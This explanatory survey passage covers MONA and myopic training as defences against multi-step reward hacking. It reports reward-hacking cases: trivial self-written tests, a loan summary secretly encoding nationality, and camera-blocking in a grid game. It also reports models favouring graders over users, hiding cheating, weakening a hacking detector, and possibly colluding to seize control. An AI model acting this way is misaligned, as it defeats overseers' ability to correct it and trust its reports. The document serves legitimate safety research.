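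The theorem describes the training objective and doesn't establish what goals the trained system has. The objective also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, for example by making a bad action look promising.

Two other results in the paper are relevant to Ngo's worry about performance. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would collect after the action, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert, because it chooses the best next step instead of copying the expert's choice as an imitator would. If approval equals the future reward that the best possible strategy would collect, MONA finds a best possible strategy.

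The second result also implies that perfectly accurate approval could teach a MONA agent to exploit a flaw in the reward function, because the strategy with the highest total reward may be one that exploits the flaw. This agrees with Ngo's conversion, in which the right feedback makes the two kinds of training equivalent. MONA is safer only if the overseer withholds approval from steps whose later results it would not understand or want.

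Developers can also choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary RL. With a horizon of M steps, the objective is the sum of the rewards for the current step and the next M steps, plus the overseer's approval for what follows. Unlike a discount rate, which makes later rewards count gradually less, this method counts rewards up to a cut-off and leaves out the rest. The omitted rewards can still influence the agent indirectly, because its score at one step depends on how it will act at the next few, and training has shaped those actions using rewards from further ahead.

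A longer horizon generally makes an agent more capable and gives it more opportunity for multi-step hacks, but there are exceptions. In a small example in the paper, an agent that optimises one step gets a total reward of 91, while one that optimises two steps gets −91. An agent could also learn a long hack by chance if the steps that set it up happened to earn high reward within the horizon. According to the paper, this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

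MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website, so the size of a step also matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate each one accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within one. They acknowledge that this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

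### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, the overseer imagines completing the task itself and approves an action only if it would help. This is restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, so the overseer could instead predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without observing what the agent does next. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases and use it in their main experiments.

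The overseer could also delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. The paper lists prediction markets among the good options but later warns about them. Its example is an experiment in which a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then uses the summary to decide on the loan. Traders might notice that the summary secretly encodes the nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary and unknowingly reinforce the hack. Traders profit from predicting the reward correctly, whether or not the overseer would like how the agent obtained it.

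Other methods base approval on what happens when the task is played out. If the overseer completes the task in a realistic simulator or in the real environment, the agent has an incentive to steer the overseer into unknowingly finishing a hack. In the loan experiment, hacking returned when a fixed model completed the task this way. If the agent itself completes the task in a simulator, its incentives are close to those of ordinary RL, except that it gains nothing from exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks. In the most extreme case, the overseer replays the whole episode in the real environment and calculates approval from the final reward, which recreates ordinary RL.

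Safety decreases along this line because approval depends increasingly on an action's results and less on whether the overseer understands why it should work. An overseer who relies on their own prediction gives no approval for a hack they can't foresee. Once someone plays the task out, the same hack produces a high reward, which raises the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began this work in a simple grid game, where the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. Heath replaced exact approval with a learned estimate of the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, minus a learned estimate of the probability that it belongs to the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9%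 of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat.

### Limits and recommended use

MONA does not address single-step reward hacks. A chatbot can still flatter its users, and a coding agent can still write a program that checks for the expected test cases and returns the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than hacks spread over several steps, but they call this a pragmatic argument. MONA also needs other methods of oversight.

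A MONA agent will also usually earn less measured reward than one trained with ordinary RL, because only ordinary RL maximises the total. Some of that lost reward reflects real capability. AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. Giving up this capability is worthwhile only when the measured reward is unreliable. If the reward is flawed, a surprising strategy that scores well might be a hack, but Go doesn't have this problem because its rules define winning exactly.

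MONA also does not guarantee anything about goals that a system acquires in other ways. For example, if developers give a model a lasting character, it might pursue multi-step hacks that its RL training never encouraged. The MONA team also acknowledged, citing Ngo's arguments, that an agent might reason about its own goals and take a single action that commits its future selves to them. Training would give the agent no incentive to do this, but might still happen to select an agent that does.

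A few months after publication, the team compared MONA with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings. Raters typically judge one response at a time, so RLHF is a form of myopic training on human approval. The team argued that, like MONA, it avoids multi-step hacks and is safer in this respect than RL on final outcomes. MONA can also optimise a reward from the environment over one step or a limited number of steps, and use approval for everything beyond that.

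Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised against training the systems of 2025 with MONA. They thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They also warned against using full-length ordinary RL on any system with a monitor in its training signal, unless developers would accept hidden reasoning. They expected MONA to become more important as models grew capable enough to escape detection or prevent people from correcting them, especially if the models could copy themselves.

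## What experiments and trained models show

Most experiments on myopic training use small, artificial tasks, where researchers know in advance which behaviour would show that an agent takes later rewards into account. They can rarely know this with a large model.

### When a discount rate of zero is not enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that learners with a discount rate of zero can still act for the sake of later reward. Their agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

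| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns half a point more now and reduces the next step's reward by one point. Steady cooperation therefore averages 0 and steady defection −0.5, but an agent that counts only the present reward should defect every time.

Agents trained with a discount rate of zero almost always defected. But when the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. This method trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. No agent's own training gave credit for later reward, but agents that happened to cooperate scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. Larger populations and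 more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

Cooperation can also persist without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, again with a discount rate of zero. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that seldom changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can then estimate that the two actions are about equally good. The same correlation between past and present choices stops Xu and Hubinger's superrational agents from pressing the button, although the Q-learning agent doesn't reason about its predecessors.

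To counter this, the researchers moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. Cooperation then fell to nearly the original level in most settings, though it remained as high as 20% with ten agents and a comparison at every step. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made the system more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further.

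These results suggest a practical worry about MONA. If a developer trains several models myopically and keeps the one with the best long-run results, that choice is itself an outer loop and could select for the far-sighted behaviour the training was meant to avoid.

### MONA against ordinary RL

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three tasks. In each comparison, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in that ordinary RL passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

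In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed, so Gemini could make the second step easy by writing correct but trivial tests. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

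Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL reached a higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that the agent had not written. One problem asked for a program that sorts a list. The ordinary RL agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. A small penalty for long programs probably added to the incentive to return the input unchanged, which takes less code than sorting it.

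The hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary RL agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising words in a sentence, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agent was hacking openly. Agents trained with both methods tried the hack during training, so MONA's success was not just due to its agents failing to discover it.

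In the second task, the loan experiment, the agent had to summarize an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the application from that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer 100% of the time and cash flow 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent relying on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one using nationality could average 1. Across five runs of each method, agents trained with ordinary RL came to rely on nationality and those trained with MONA did not. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, the best possible average without using nationality.

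Hacking returned when a fixed model made the decision and the reward from that decision was used as the approval for the agent's summary, even though the agent was still optimising only one step. MONA had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its later self, but not its incentive to influence the fixed model.

### Horizon and approval in the camera task

The third task was the camera game that Heath later extended, usually played on a 4×4 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box that goes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice.

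Suppose the intended strategy takes 10 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended strategy scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the hack scores 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. The extra box adds 1 point and each extra step subtracts 0.01, so the hack scores higher unless it takes at least 100 more steps than the intended strategy. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so an agent that can complete the hack always gets more reward by doing so.

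With accurate approval, the one-step MONA agent did not hack. As the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon, hacking became more common. When they added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent completed the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. A developer would have to find one of these horizons, and in a real task could not do so by watching for the point at which hacking begins, because the hack may be invisible.

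Approval mainly affected the agent's competence. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent trained with very inaccurate approval.

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. MONA removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch had taken. A method can prevent hacking merely by steering an agent away from discovering the hack, but this agent already knew it, so MONA must have worked by changing what training reinforced.

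The approval in these experiments was unusually well informed. The researchers calculated it from a strategy that already solved the task as intended, then added errors to the approval. The game therefore shows that an agent with short-sighted training can follow good advice without learning the hack, but it does not show whether a human overseer could give such advice on a hard task. The programming task is stronger evidence on that point, because the feedback on the tests was crude and the agent trained with MONA still wrote good programs.

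Heath later examined the released data for the game, which came from runs with neural networks. Agents trained with ordinary RL hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA and ideal approval hacked 0% of the time and almost always behaved as intended. These figures come from Google DeepMind's own runs, so they confirm the published contrast but are not an independent replication.

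In Heath's own short runs with learned approval, no version produced strong hacking, but the agents mostly failed at the task. Most versions were run only once. Heath suggested that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach any coherent strategy, including hacking. Longer runs might restore competence or bring the hacking back.

Tasks this small can isolate a cause because the researchers know what the hack is, can give both methods the same feedback, and can check the result against a correct standard. But they chose hacks that divide cleanly into a setup step and a payoff step. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours, or about how often hacks in ordinary training take this form. An abandoned fourth task shows how much depends on the design. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions,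 and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on normal bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attributed this to the learning setup.

### Do models trained step by step look only one step ahead?

The MONA experiments measured behaviour, so they do not show whether myopic training produces myopic cognition. Language models offer some evidence, because they are first trained to predict one word at a time.

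Training a language model to predict the next word is only partly myopic. The model reuses calculations from earlier words when it predicts later ones, so training on an error in a later word also adjusts those earlier calculations. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024) compared ordinary training with a version that blocked these adjustments. On an artificial task, ordinary training clearly taught the model to prepare information that only later predictions would need. On natural text, they found much less of this preparation in a small model, because the calculations that helped with later words mostly helped with the current word too. They found more of it in larger models.

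*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) found clear planning in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the second line, then wrote the line to end with that word. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Claude's later training rewards whole responses, so the experiment cannot show that word-by-word training alone produced the planning.

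Both findings count against the idea that feedback on single steps produces a system that thinks only one step ahead. They are weaker evidence against Hubinger's version of myopia, which allows a model to reason about the future as long as its objective concerns only its present output. A model can plan a rhyme only because the plan helps it choose the next word. Testing for this kind of myopia requires evidence about the model's objective.

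### Models that work for the grader

Some of that evidence comes from research on reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure it at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between how often the two copies use the style:

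grader gap = rate when the grader wants the style − rate when the user wants it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. Using two copies with opposite beliefs matters because a single belief could change a model's behaviour for other reasons, for example by making one style more familiar.

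The researchers applied the method to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from an RL run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This belief had much less effect on an early version. To check the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. On one coding style, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

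This fits the view that RL can teach a model to pursue reward itself, but does not show how far ahead the model looks. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count two kinds of model as reward-seeking. One seeks approval for its own sake and could be myopic. The other seeks approval to protect some further goal and could be deceptively aligned.

In 2025, Rohin Shah remarked that little serious reward hacking was occurring. Evidence from 2026 makes that harder to defend, at least for models still in training. Højmark and colleagues note that several frontier models have reasoned during training about what the grader wants, without special prompting. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. They also cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's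 internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes changed its behaviour.

A model can be aware of a grader without hacking. A reward-seeking model may behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour, and another model may hack out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward. These figures also do not separate single-step hacks from multi-step ones, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how much MONA would have helped.

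### Reward beyond the episode

How far a reward-seeker looks ahead affects how dangerous it is. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (Woodruff and Mallen, 2026) compares models that seek reward only in the current episode with models that also seek it for other copies of themselves. Only the second kind has a reason to hide its faults to avoid being withdrawn from use, because the first doesn't seek reward in later episodes. The second kind could also cooperate with other copies to seize control of its own rewards.

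Woodruff and Mallen doubted that training is certain to produce the first kind, even though it gives credit only for reward within the episode. Text about AI usually refers to a model by a single name, so a model may learn to think of all its copies as itself before RL begins. If episodes never affect one another, caring about the other copies doesn't reduce reward, so training doesn't select against it.

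A model's concern for reward beyond the current episode starts to lower its training score when episodes interact. For example, developers may train a model to confess in a separate episode to any cheating in the main one. A model that wanted to protect future reward might conceal the cheat so that developers would not fix the flaw it exploited, and would then score worse on the confession. Training could then narrow the model's concern to the current episode. It could also teach the model to confess for now in order to protect its wider aim, which would be deceptive alignment.

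Woodruff and Mallen estimate that, if near-future models seek reward, there is a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode. They give a 25% chance that the models care about more than the current episode and protect that wider concern during training, and a 20% chance that they have the wider concern but don't protect it. These estimates are judgements, and there is little direct evidence. They cite a model that researchers deliberately trained to reward-hack. When asked to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector, it tried to weaken them, even though nobody would use the detector on that episode.

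### Problems with models that stay short-sighted

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that a model seeking the reward for a single action might be less likely to take over than one seeking reward for a whole episode, and just as useful in ordinary work. But a model that wants only immediate reward may have no reason to try hard when the result will arrive much later.

Arun Jose's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that forecasts well up to a month ahead. When asked in August about a November election, it gives an impressive but unreliable answer, because in training a grader judged its long-range forecasts by how they looked at the time. Jose proposes a chain of shorter forecasts. In August, the model predicts the answer it will give in September. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election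 result. Each answer is rewarded for matching the next one, and the last for matching the actual result. If the model has an incentive to be accurate at every later step, its best strategy in August is also to be accurate.

The proposal resembles the way ordinary RL passes information about a late reward back through its estimates, but each forecaster needs to care only about the next check. Jose reports no experiment. The method works only if the model believes it will receive the promised rewards and developers keep control of those rewards until the last forecast. A forecast that influences events could still be self-fulfilling, as in Demski's example of the absolutely myopic forecaster.

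Outsiders might also exploit the model's interest in reward. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research examined this problem in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that many such models take few resources to satisfy, so other people or AI systems trying to gain power could win their help, possibly from a distance and without breaking into the developer's project. A model with no long-term goal could therefore still help someone else pursue one.
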